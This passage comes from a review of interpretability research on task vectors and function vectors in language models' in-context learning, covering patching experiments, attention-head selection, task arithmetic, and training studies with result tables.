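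A model could instead compare the query with each demonstration and adapt the output of the most similar one, in which case a summary made without the query would not be enough. The architecture doesn't enforce the split, because the final arrow can draw on both the demonstrations and the query at every layer.

Hendel and colleagues proposed that the first L layers at the final arrow play the part of A and the remaining layers play the part of f. They separated the two with two prompts:

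1. Run the demonstrations with a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ, the task vector.
2. Run the real query alone, as in "Corn →", overwrite the arrow's hidden state after layer L with θ, and let the later layers finish.

If the model answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from θ and the query, "corn", from the second prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query in the first prompt and blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly.

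They chose L by testing different layers on a separate development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, although these had between 28 and 60 layers. Tikhonov and colleagues later reported a peak at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. A patch made too early presumably carries an incomplete representation of the task, while one made too late may leave too few layers to process the query. Zahedi and colleagues saw such a late cut-off in five-shot capital prompts on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. Replacing the hidden state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but left it unchanged from layer 22. By then, the necessary information about the country had already passed to later tokens.

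Hendel and colleagues compared the patched model with the same model given ordinary demonstrations and with a zero-shot baseline given only the query. Patching kept about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations, while the baseline reached only 10–20%. Averaging their figures for LLaMA 7B over the 18 tasks gives 13% for the baseline, 78% for the patched model and 86% with demonstrations.

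The vectors also worked on relations where GPT-2 had shown no argument stage. On the person-to-language task, where many people share one language, patched LLaMA 7B scored 0.68, against 0.78 with demonstrations. On antonyms it scored 0.74, against 0.76. Feucht and colleagues point out that a fixed offset can't produce opposites, because the same step would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and from "impossible" to "possible". A task vector that handles opposites therefore probably does more than supply an offset, and may specify what the later layers look up.

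### Conflicting tasks

The patched prompt contains no demonstrations, so the test shows that one vector can be enough, but not that a model normally relies on it. Hendel and colleagues therefore left the demonstrations in place and injected the vector of a different task that takes the same inputs. If the later layers still used the demonstrations, this should have weakened the injected vector's effect.

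| Demonstrations | Injected vector | Demonstrated task, no injection | Injected task, after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The first row is the most convincing. With no demonstrations, none of the seven models ever produced a gerund, but here the model produced one 95% of the time, even with past-tense demonstrations in the prompt. The baseline for uppercasing was also zero in every model, so the second row is good evidence, though almost a quarter of the answers did not follow the injected vector. The paper doesn't break those answers down, so they could come from the demonstrations or from general disruption.

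The list result is harder to interpret because five of the seven models picked the first item more than half the time without any demonstrations. An injection that only erased "last item" might return the model to that default and produce much the same accuracy.

### Clusters and decoded words

Hendel and colleagues then checked whether the vector depended on the prompt's exact wording. They made 50 vectors per task for LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. A two-dimensional t-SNE map, which keeps near neighbours together, showed a separate cluster for each task, with related tasks often side by side.

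The vector is evidently stable, but the clusters could reflect the prompts' vocabulary rather than the rule. French-to-English prompts all contain French and English words, so their vectors would cluster even if they encoded only that. The patching results are better evidence because the vector has to produce correct answers in those experiments.

Decoding the vectors into words gave more direct hints about their content. For LLaMA 13B, the top words for the previous-letter task included "alphabet" and "preceding", and those for the French-to-English task included "English". The list for the capitals task began with "Paris" and included "capital" and "cities". None of the descriptive words had appeared in the prompts.

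In other models the decoded words were less informative. GPT-J's vector for gerunds decoded to "getting", "storing" and "working", which are examples of the output rather than a description of the rule. Pythia 12B's gerund vector decoded mostly to fragments and common words such as "in", "t" and "the", yet the patched model scored 0.86 on that task against 0.96 with demonstrations, so a vector can work without being readable. The Dallas example showed that a readable word may also have no effect on the output, so "alphabet" and "preceding" are suggestive at best. Hendel and colleagues did not test whether removing those words from the vector changed the answers.

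### Reading the results task by task

Some of the tasks in the averages test the hypothesis much more strongly than others. The rows below come from Hendel and colleagues' full results. The last column gives the restored share, which here means the fraction of the accuracy gain from demonstrations that the patch keeps.

| Task and model | No demonstrations | Patched | With demonstrations | Share of the gain kept |
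|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item, LLaMA 7B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 85% |
| Last item, LLaMA 7B | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Previous letter, LLaMA 7B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Previous letter, LLaMA 30B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Location to continent, LLaMA 7B | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 94% |
| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 24% |
| Spanish to English, Pythia 2.8B | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 92% |

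Small differences between these scores mean little. The patched scores and the scores with demonstrations are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 test queries per task. A score near 0.75 would then have a margin of error of about 12 points. LLaMA 7B did slightly better on next letter with the patch (0.94) than with demonstrations (0.88), but the gap would be only three answers.

On the task of giving the first item of a list, LLaMA 7B scored 0.87 with no demonstrations, perhaps because a model that starts to copy out "a,b,c" begins with "a". Demonstrations could add at most 0.13, so the patched score of 0.98 shows little more than that the patch did no harm. A vector with no information about the task might have scored nearly as well. The last-item task uses the same kind of input but had a baseline of 0.03, so its perfect patched score is much stronger evidence that the vector carries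 information about the task.

Category averages hide the high baselines of individual tasks. The six algorithmic tasks have an average baseline of 16% in LLaMA 7B, but this falls to 2% without the first-item task. In the later suite from Dong and colleagues, the algorithmic category also had the highest baseline of the five, at 14%. A task with a high baseline is still useful for detecting vectors that damage the model.

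On the location-to-continent task, the baseline is only 2%, but a vector that merely made the model name the most common continent would get some answers right. Hendel and colleagues give no score for that strategy, so it is unknown how much of the 0.68 score depends on the particular location. The same uncertainty applies to religions and, to a lesser degree, languages. It hardly affects capitals, because every country needs a different answer.

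The previous-letter task was the hardest for most of the models, even with demonstrations. Scores ranged from 0.32 in Pythia 6.9B to 0.80 in LLaMA 30B, while scores on the next-letter task never fell below 0.76. With the patch, Pythia 6.9B scored 0.28, a drop of only 0.04 from an already low score. When a model does this poorly with demonstrations, a low patched score can't count against the hypothesis, and a patched score close to the normal one is only weak support. LLaMA 30B is a better test because its normal score was high, and the patch lowered that score by 0.24.

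Attention heads that favour counting upwards may explain why the previous-letter task is so hard. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that promote the next item in an ordered series, such as Tuesday after Monday or B after A, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with up to 12 billion parameters. These heads favour later items over earlier ones, so they would help little with finding the previous letter and might interfere. Gould and colleagues did not test that task, so this remains a guess. It would fit the results from LLaMA 13B, where "preceding" was among the words decoded from the task vector but the model got only half the answers right. The model may have identified the task without being able to carry it out reliably.

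In English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B scored 0.76 with demonstrations and 0.26 with the task vector patched in. The baseline was only 0.10 and the model could clearly translate these words, so the failure lies in the single vector as Hendel and colleagues extracted it. English-to-French accuracy also fell, from 0.60 to 0.28. For translation into English, the vector kept most of the gain. GPT-J and the larger Pythia models also lost more when translating out of English, while the LLaMA models lost far less. Pythia 2.8B still kept about 86% of its normal accuracy over the whole suite, so the average hides these differences.

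The drop does not show where the missing information was. The vector may have encoded translation but not Spanish as the target language, or the best layer for this task may differ from the one that suited the others. Later layers may also normally use the Spanish words in the demonstrations, which the patched prompt omits. A list of the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. French words would suggest that the vector lacked the target language, while repeated English words would suggest that it had not induced translation.

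## Function vectors and the forty-task suite, 2023

Hendel and colleagues moved a whole hidden state from one prompt to another but did not investigate which parts of the network had encoded the task in it. Todd and colleagues, whose preprint also came out in October 2023, looked for those parts.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" begins with a rough experiment in GPT-J. The researchers averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while the model read a single new word. The model produced the opposite of the word 24.3% of the time. Because a hidden state holds much besides the task, the researchers then tried to build a cleaner vector from attention heads, the only components that can carry information from the demonstrations to the last token.

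### Choosing ten heads out of 448

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. The procedure for choosing among these 448 heads has five steps:

1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations and average each head's output at the last token. Use only prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Take a prompt with shuffled outputs, such as "bright: fragile, lost: narrow, fast:", and record the probability of the right answer, "slow".
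3. Run the same prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1. Record the change in the probability of "slow".
4. Repeat this for every head, with 25 shuffled prompts for each task, and average the changes for each head.
5. Keep the ten heads with the largest average gain. For any task, the sum of their average outputs on that task is its function vector.

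Todd and colleagues call the change in step 3 the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := ā(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to the right answer y, and ā(t) is the average output of head a on task t. The sign := marks the replacement. If the probability of "slow" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these values, first over a task's prompts and then over the tasks. With A as the set of selected heads, the function vector for task t is

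v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the heads a in A

The heads in A are the same for every task. The vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only because those heads have different average outputs on the two tasks.

Each attention head has only a small effect on its own. The strongest one in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average, and the strongest of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B raised it by about 0.037. The team used ten heads for GPT-J because the benefit of adding more levelled off around that number on most tasks. They used more for larger models, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B.

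At the last token, the selected heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, as induction heads might. But when Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J repeated sequences of random tokens, only three of the ten heads clearly behaved like induction heads. Later work examined what the other heads contribute. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, scored heads on 37 of the same tasks.

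The ranking finds useful heads, but not all of them. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) selected heads without patching, choosing those whose output on task prompts differed most from what their average behaviour on ordinary text would predict. In GPT-J, their selection included four to seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads, and the resulting vectors worked equally well.

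In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods selected only two or three of the same heads out of ten. Summing the average outputs of the heads chosen by patching gave 91% accuracy on capitals, compared with 1% for the other set. On past tenses, the patching heads gave 47% and the other set gave 96%. So more than one group of heads can produce a working vector, and which group works better depends on the task.

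### The suite

The suite contains over 40 tasks, more than twice as many as Hendel and colleagues used. Most of the main results concern six of them: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past, and singular to plural.

| Group | Examples of tasks | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | antonyms, synonyms | a published set of word pairs |
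| Translation | English to French, German or Spanish | published bilingual word lists |
| Word form | present to past, singular to plural, capitalise | mostly lists built by the team, some with ChatGPT |
| Facts | country to capital or currency, landmark to country, athlete to sport | ChatGPT, Wikipedia and an earlier dataset on relations |
| Sequences | next item, previous item | days, months, letters and numbers |
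| Classification and questions | film reviews, news topics, multiple-choice questions | standard test collections |
| Extraction | last item of a list, the fruit among animals, the person named in a sentence | lists built by the team and a standard collection of news text |

Todd and colleagues call the first six groups abstractive, because they require information that the prompt doesn't contain. In extractive tasks, the answer is in the prompt and the model has to find it. They ranked the heads using only abstractive tasks (18 for GPT-J), yet vectors built from the same heads also made the model extract the right item much more often.

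The word lists are larger than those of most earlier suites, with 2,398 antonym pairs and 4,705 English–French pairs. The team removed cognates from the translation lists because a model could get many of them right by copying the input almost unchanged. Where a word had several accepted answers, the team used GPT-4 to help pick one, so some valid answers count as wrong. For "advertisement", the list has "publicité", but the French vector also promoted the beginning of "annonce", another valid translation.

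When an answer has several tokens, the score depends only on the first, so "Pret" is enough for Pretoria. The suite can therefore include capitals that a single-token rule would exclude, but a wrong word that starts with the same token can also be scored as correct.

### Adding the vector to a prompt

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). They did this on prompts containing ten demonstrations with shuffled outputs and on prompts containing only the query. The table gives average accuracy on the six main tasks.

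| Model | Shuffled outputs | Shuffled, with vector | Query only | Query only, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

When the prompt contained only the query, the vectors brought GPT-J to an average of 46.1% and Llama 2 70B to 74.2% on 34 further tasks. In a separate experiment on GPT-J, zero-shot scores varied widely by task, from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capitals.

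These scores cover only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The 57.5% is therefore the share of those queries that the vector recovers, and it is not directly comparable with Hendel and colleagues' accuracies. Todd and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-J without the filter and found only slightly lower scores on a few tasks.

The filter matters more when demonstrations work poorly. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used it on a task that asks for the negating word in a sentence, such as "not". Their vector reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J, but only on the 62% of sentences that the model got right from ten demonstrations. On the harder task of marking which words the negation affects, the vectors had little effect in GPT-J even on the filtered sentences.

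The selected heads did much better than the average hidden state, which raised GPT-J only to 9.5% with the query alone. Part of that gap may arise because the average contains information unrelated to the task. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) replicated the gain from function vectors on GPT-J and also tried mean-centring, which subtracts a general average from the task's hidden states. Mean-centring reached 45.7% on the same six tasks, though at layer 15 instead of layer 9. Choosing heads by patching is thus one way to isolate the task, and simple subtraction achieves much of the same effect.

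### What shuffled outputs leave intact

GPT-J scored 5.5% with the query alone but 39.1% with ten wrongly paired demonstrations. The pairs cannot have taught the model the correct mapping, but they still contained a lot of information about the task. If every input is an English word and every output a French one, translation is an obvious guess however the words are paired. The task is just as easy to recognise from a shuffled list of countries and capitals. Antonyms are harder to recognise this way because the inputs and outputs are both ordinary English words.

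Shuffling also preserves the format, as random labels did in the experiments by Min and colleagues, and format alone can determine whether an answer is counted as correct. Given "21" as a question with no examples, GPT-J output "I don't know". With the vector for the next-item task, it output "22", so the zero-shot failure doesn't mean the model cannot count.

Models can therefore still do what Pan and colleagues called task recognition when demonstrations are shuffled. How much this helps depends on the number of possible answers. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio recordings in prompts for two models that accept sound. Both models followed the required output format as well as before, and performance held up on tasks with only two or four categories. Speech transcription got worse because its outputs are open-ended.

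The high baseline affects how to read the head ranking. The ten cities in a shuffled capital prompt already show that the answer is a city, so a head that carries only that information can add little. The ranking should therefore favour heads that carry the information correct pairing adds. But the function vector uses the whole average output of each selected head, so it can also carry the type of answer.

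Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the type of answer, but with the query alone, the vector has to supply both. This fits the results for the average hidden state, which brought GPT-J to 79.5% accuracy on shuffled prompts but left it very low on the query alone. It also makes the zero-shot gain the stronger evidence, even though zero-shot accuracy was only 57.5%, compared with 90.8% on shuffled prompts.

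In GPT-2 Small, a very small model, adding a vector can produce the right type of answer without the correct mapping. Adler and colleagues built vectors for this model by subtracting each head's expected output on ordinary text from its average output on capital prompts. With such a vector added, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, a perfect score if only the type of answer is checked, but it almost never named the right one. It tended to repeat capitals from the prompts used to build the vector. The plain sum of head outputs, as Todd and colleagues compute it, produced no capitals in this model.

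### Ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether vectors from question-and-answer prompts also worked in 20 other layouts, including some with labels such as "Input" and "Output" or an arrow between the words. When these prompts contained the query but no examples, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%.

They then put the query into ordinary sentences. Without a vector, GPT-J gave the task's answer at most 2.7% of the time on the prompts below. The table shows its accuracy with each vector.

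| Sentence, with x as the query | Antonym | English to French | Present to past | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| A sentence about looking "x" up in a dictionary | 46.0% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
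| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 77.0% |

The last sentence is the most informative test for antonyms because its wording prompts for a synonym. GPT-J with the antonym vector wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct". The vector evidently overrode the wording more than half the time. The wording still matters, though, as most of the vectors had much less effect on the third sentence, perhaps because "I usually" is normally followed by a verb.

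The function vector for capitals also worked. GPT-J completed "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" with "Florence", but with "Rome" when the vector was added. Some of these sentence templates can produce a capital without the vector, and this one did so 23.2% of the time. Adding the vector raised that to 70.4%.

These scores are more lenient than the earlier ones. The right word could appear anywhere in the next five tokens (ten for capitals), and the team added the vector again at every new token. That may be why the past-tense vector seems to do better in sentences than with the query alone. With the French vector, GPT-J translated "knight" as "chevalier" and then continued the text in French. The vector might encode a general switch to French, or adding it at every token might have kept steering the model towards translation. Later research tried to separate the intended mapping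 from related behaviours like this.

### Whether the decoded words are enough

A function vector may work simply by raising the scores of a set of words. The capital vector, decoded directly, gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The past-tense vector gives verbs such as "received" and "changed". If raising these scores were all a function vector did, any vector that decodes to the same words should have the same effect.

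Todd and colleagues built such vectors by optimisation. They used the decoder to convert the function vector into a probability distribution over tokens, then searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution. One version matched only the 100 most likely tokens, and the other matched all 50,000 or so. Both matches were nearly perfect. The table shows GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with each vector.

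| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On most tasks, the top 100 words preserved little of the effect. The exception is capitals, where the explanation by vocabulary is somewhat plausible. The last column is harder to interpret because the full distribution contains far more numbers than the vector itself. Matching it may therefore come close to recovering the original vector, including parts unrelated to recognisable words. For example, the English-to-French function vector decodes to nonsense, yet a vector that reproduces the full distribution works almost as well as the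 original.

Other tasks show the opposite failure. The vector for film reviews decodes to "positive" and "negative", and the one for athletes decodes to "basketball", "football" and other sports. Neither vector had much effect on GPT-J's accuracy, because they contained the right set of answers but not which answer went with which input.

Adding the vector promotes more specific tokens than those in the decoded list. With "South Africa" as the query, the probability of the first token of "Pretoria" rose the most, about a hundredfold. The first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town came next, while London rose only about fourfold. The vector's effect therefore depends on the country in the prompt. Because it also promoted South African cities other than the main capital, the vector may encode something closer to "a major city of this country, preferably the capital".

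Nadaf found the same gap between the words a vector decodes to and its effect in six newer models. Nadaf built the vectors differently, by subtracting the average hidden states without demonstrations from the average hidden states with demonstrations. Even vectors with more than 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of words.

### Why late layers matter

Todd and colleagues also varied the layer at which they added the vector. Accuracy was highest when they added it in the early and middle layers, and fell sharply to almost zero about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the drop came after layer 48.

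This is evidence against a simple offset. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a vector added at layer 60 reaches the decoder at least as directly as one added at layer 20. If the vector pointed from "Italy" to "Rome", adding it late should work, but it fails, which suggests that the layers in between must use it to compute the answer. By contrast, the capital vector that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 worked in late layers and had little or no effect in early ones.

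Cyclic tasks support the same conclusion. With the next-item vector, GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". Without the vector, it repeated each input. A fixed offset v cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot produce opposites. Adding v seven times would have to lead back to the same day, so w + 7v = w, and v would have to be zero.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest another possible reason for the late drop. Adding a vector leaves the results of earlier layers in place, and a late addition may be unable to correct them. Replacing the hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did, removes those results. In Yanaka and Yamamoto's negation experiments, replacement tended to remain effective at later layers than addition did. The drop therefore depends partly on the method of intervention, and its exact position does not necessarily mark where the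 model begins to carry out the task.

The experiment adds the selected heads' average outputs at layer 9, but some of those heads are in later layers, one as late as layer 24. To see whether this mattered, Todd and colleagues added each head's average output at its own layer instead. The results were about as good overall, though worse for French and better for past tenses, so the effect does not depend on moving the outputs to one early layer.

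### Adding and subtracting tasks

The word arithmetic of 2013 combined words to obtain another word. Todd and colleagues tried the same with whole tasks. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", First-Copy should return Italy, First-Capital should return Rome and Last-Copy should return France. From the vectors for these three tasks they made a vector for a fourth:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

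Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital should leave something like "give the capital", and adding Last-Copy supplies "use the last item", so the composed vector should produce Paris. The comparison vector was extracted in the usual way from demonstrations of Last-Capital. These scores include queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Task on the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
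|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Country to capital | Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Country to capital | Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Present to past | GPT-J | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Present to past | Llama 2 70B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| English to French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| English to French | Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
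| Antonym | GPT-J | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In the first row, the composed vector did nearly twice as well as ten demonstrations of the actual task. GPT-J could evidently pick the last country and name its capital, but had trouble inferring the task from examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms, which would explain why the vectors can be combined.

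The advantage did not carry over to Llama 2 13B, where the composed vector scored half as high as the extracted one. The arithmetic failed there, since the extracted vector worked well. The French result has a different cause. Llama 2 70B translated the last word correctly 84% of the time with demonstrations, but even the vector extracted from those demonstrations reached only 13%. Either the selected heads do not carry enough information about the task, or adding the vector once, at the last token, is the wrong way to apply it.

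## How task representations form in training and build up from examples, 2025 to 2026

The models in the 2023 experiments were already trained, so the results could not show when a model starts to form task vectors or whether it needs them. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied both questions in tiny transformers trained from scratch.

### Task vectors in tiny models

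Their main model had three layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. One of its numerical tasks was linear regression, in which every input x is a list of six random numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them, y = w · x. The weights w define the task and change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. Another task uses whole numbers below 1,000 and the rule (a·x + b) mod 1000, with nine possible combinations of a and b.

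To look for a task vector, the researchers copied the hidden state at an example's output into a prompt that contained only a start marker and a new input. On linear regression, the mean squared error was about 0.25 with the copied state, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error was slightly lower when the prompt contained the examples. Training had not rewarded the model for storing the task in a single vector.

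The vector appeared only under some conditions. When a separator came between each input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, Yang and colleagues found no sign that the model encoded the task. They suspect that pretrained language models rely on the arrow because they have learned what arrows mean, whereas in a tiny model the arrow is just another token in a fixed position. The vector was clearest in models of moderate depth, at about the number of examples where the error stopped falling. More layers or examples tended to spread the information out.

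In ordinary eight-layer models, copying the state worked barely better than guessing, although the same models could solve the tasks from examples. A model may therefore have inferred the task even when copying its state fails.

Yang and colleagues then made the vector an explicit goal of training by adding a second error term:

loss = error with the examples + error with only the query and the copied vector

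With this change, eight-layer models performed about as well when given the vector as when given the examples, provided the vector came from a middle or late layer. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, but the models did better on some unusual ones. For example, they adapted much better than models without the extra term when the rule in the whole-number task switched at the sixth example. The benefit on linear regression was slight. Transformers can learn from examples without a compact task vector, but having one seems to help.

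### Facts that examples could not retrieve

In these numerical tasks, the models were trained on the same kind of prompt they were later tested on. Language models, however, learn many of their facts from running text and must then retrieve them from a prompt that contains only pairs. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) separated learning the facts from retrieving them, using an artificial world of 256 subjects with eight attributes each.

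Each pretraining sequence covered one subject, like a short encyclopedia entry. It gave the subject, then 80 filler tokens, then an attribute, and repeated this pattern for other attributes. The statistics of the filler depended on the type of attribute, much as "is in" signals a country and "was built in" a year. The test prompts had no filler, so an English equivalent would be "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece" as the answer.

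A two-layer transformer learned the facts and could recall them when the filler indicated which attribute to give. On prompts with only pairs, its accuracy was close to zero. After finetuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half. It had already learned the facts about those subjects in pretraining, so finetuning must have taught it to use the examples to choose an attribute. Finetuning on sequences with one to five filler tokens also worked, even though the test prompts had none.

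After finetuning, the attention outputs in the second layer formed clusters by attribute type, which tightened as the number of examples grew, up to a point. Shifting one of these outputs towards the average for another attribute type changed the model's answer to that type. Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that the finetuned model solves the task with task vectors.

They also worked out how a one-layer model with only attention could do it. One head adds a point to every attribute of the type shown in the examples. Another head subtracts a point from every attribute that does not belong to the query's subject. For "Parthenon", after two examples with countries, the scores would be:

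| Candidate answer | Of the type shown | True of the Parthenon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | yes | yes | 1 |
| Italy | yes | no | 0 |
| Doric | no | yes | 0 |
| Gothic | no | no | −1 |

In this simplified version, an explicit relation token replaces the filler statistics. Before finetuning, the first head gets the attribute type from that token. Finetuning teaches it to get the type from the attributes in the examples, while the second head's stored facts stay the same. The heads of a trained model behaved much like this, though a different random starting point could lead to another mechanism. The construction also predicts that the model will generalise less well to new subjects if finetuning leaves out some of the possible attribute values, and experiments confirmed this.

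LLaMA and GPT-J complete capital prompts without that finetuning. Their pretraining text probably contains many lists and tables that repeat one relation across several subjects, whereas each sequence in the artificial world was about a single subject. The experiment therefore shows that storing facts is not enough for task recognition, but it does not show that pretraining cannot teach task recognition.

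### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studied which heads pretrained language models use on such prompts. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads (the ones that Todd and colleagues' patching procedure selects) in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Disabling induction heads may therefore also disable part of the function-vector mechanism, and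 lead researchers to attribute its effects to induction heads.

To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the highest-scoring heads of one kind while leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact. They disabled 1–20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

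This result was partly to be expected, because the heads were selected for helping with few-shot answers, so disabling them should hurt few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt limited this circularity by selecting heads on 26 tasks and testing on different ones. The more surprising finding is how little induction heads contributed once the overlap was removed.

They attribute the conflict with Olsson and colleagues mainly to the two studies measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Ordinary documents repeat many names and phrases, so copying helps to predict them.

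Yin and Steinhardt also tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared, so the later function-vector heads cannot easily explain the first gains.

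From this history, they conjectured that induction heads are a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, though they pointed out that some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The timing alone can't settle the question, because one ability may develop before another without being necessary for it. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training.

### Training without a reward for copying

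Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, one in the standard way and one with much less incentive to copy. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX omits from the training loss any token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and "Harry" comes up again, the second "Potter" remains in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

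After 5,000 steps, the standard model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens correctly 93.7% of the time, while the HAPAX model did so 13.3% of the time. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the drop. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in the standard model.

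Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks of the kind Todd and colleagues call abstractive. They used Hendel and colleagues' four categories and added a fifth for whole sentences and passages. Each prompt had five demonstrations. In a second condition, they excluded demonstrations that had the same output as the query.

| Category | Standard model | HAPAX model | Standard, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
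|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentences and passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did better than the standard model on some of the most familiar short word mappings, scoring 42.3% against 29.6% on capitals and 78.2% against 55.3% on past tenses. It should have done much worse on short word mappings if the other abilities depended on learning to copy first. The standard model was better at capitalising whole words, scoring 78.2% against 59.0%. The translation scores are too low to support much of a conclusion, and both models scored below 3% on antonyms.

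Leaving the correct answer out of the demonstrations exposes a model that merely repeats their labels. On the task of matching musicians with one of four instruments, the standard model fell from 23.9% to 0.0% in this condition. But the condition also favours a model that avoids repetition. In a task with two labels, if every demonstration is labelled "negative", the answer must be "positive".

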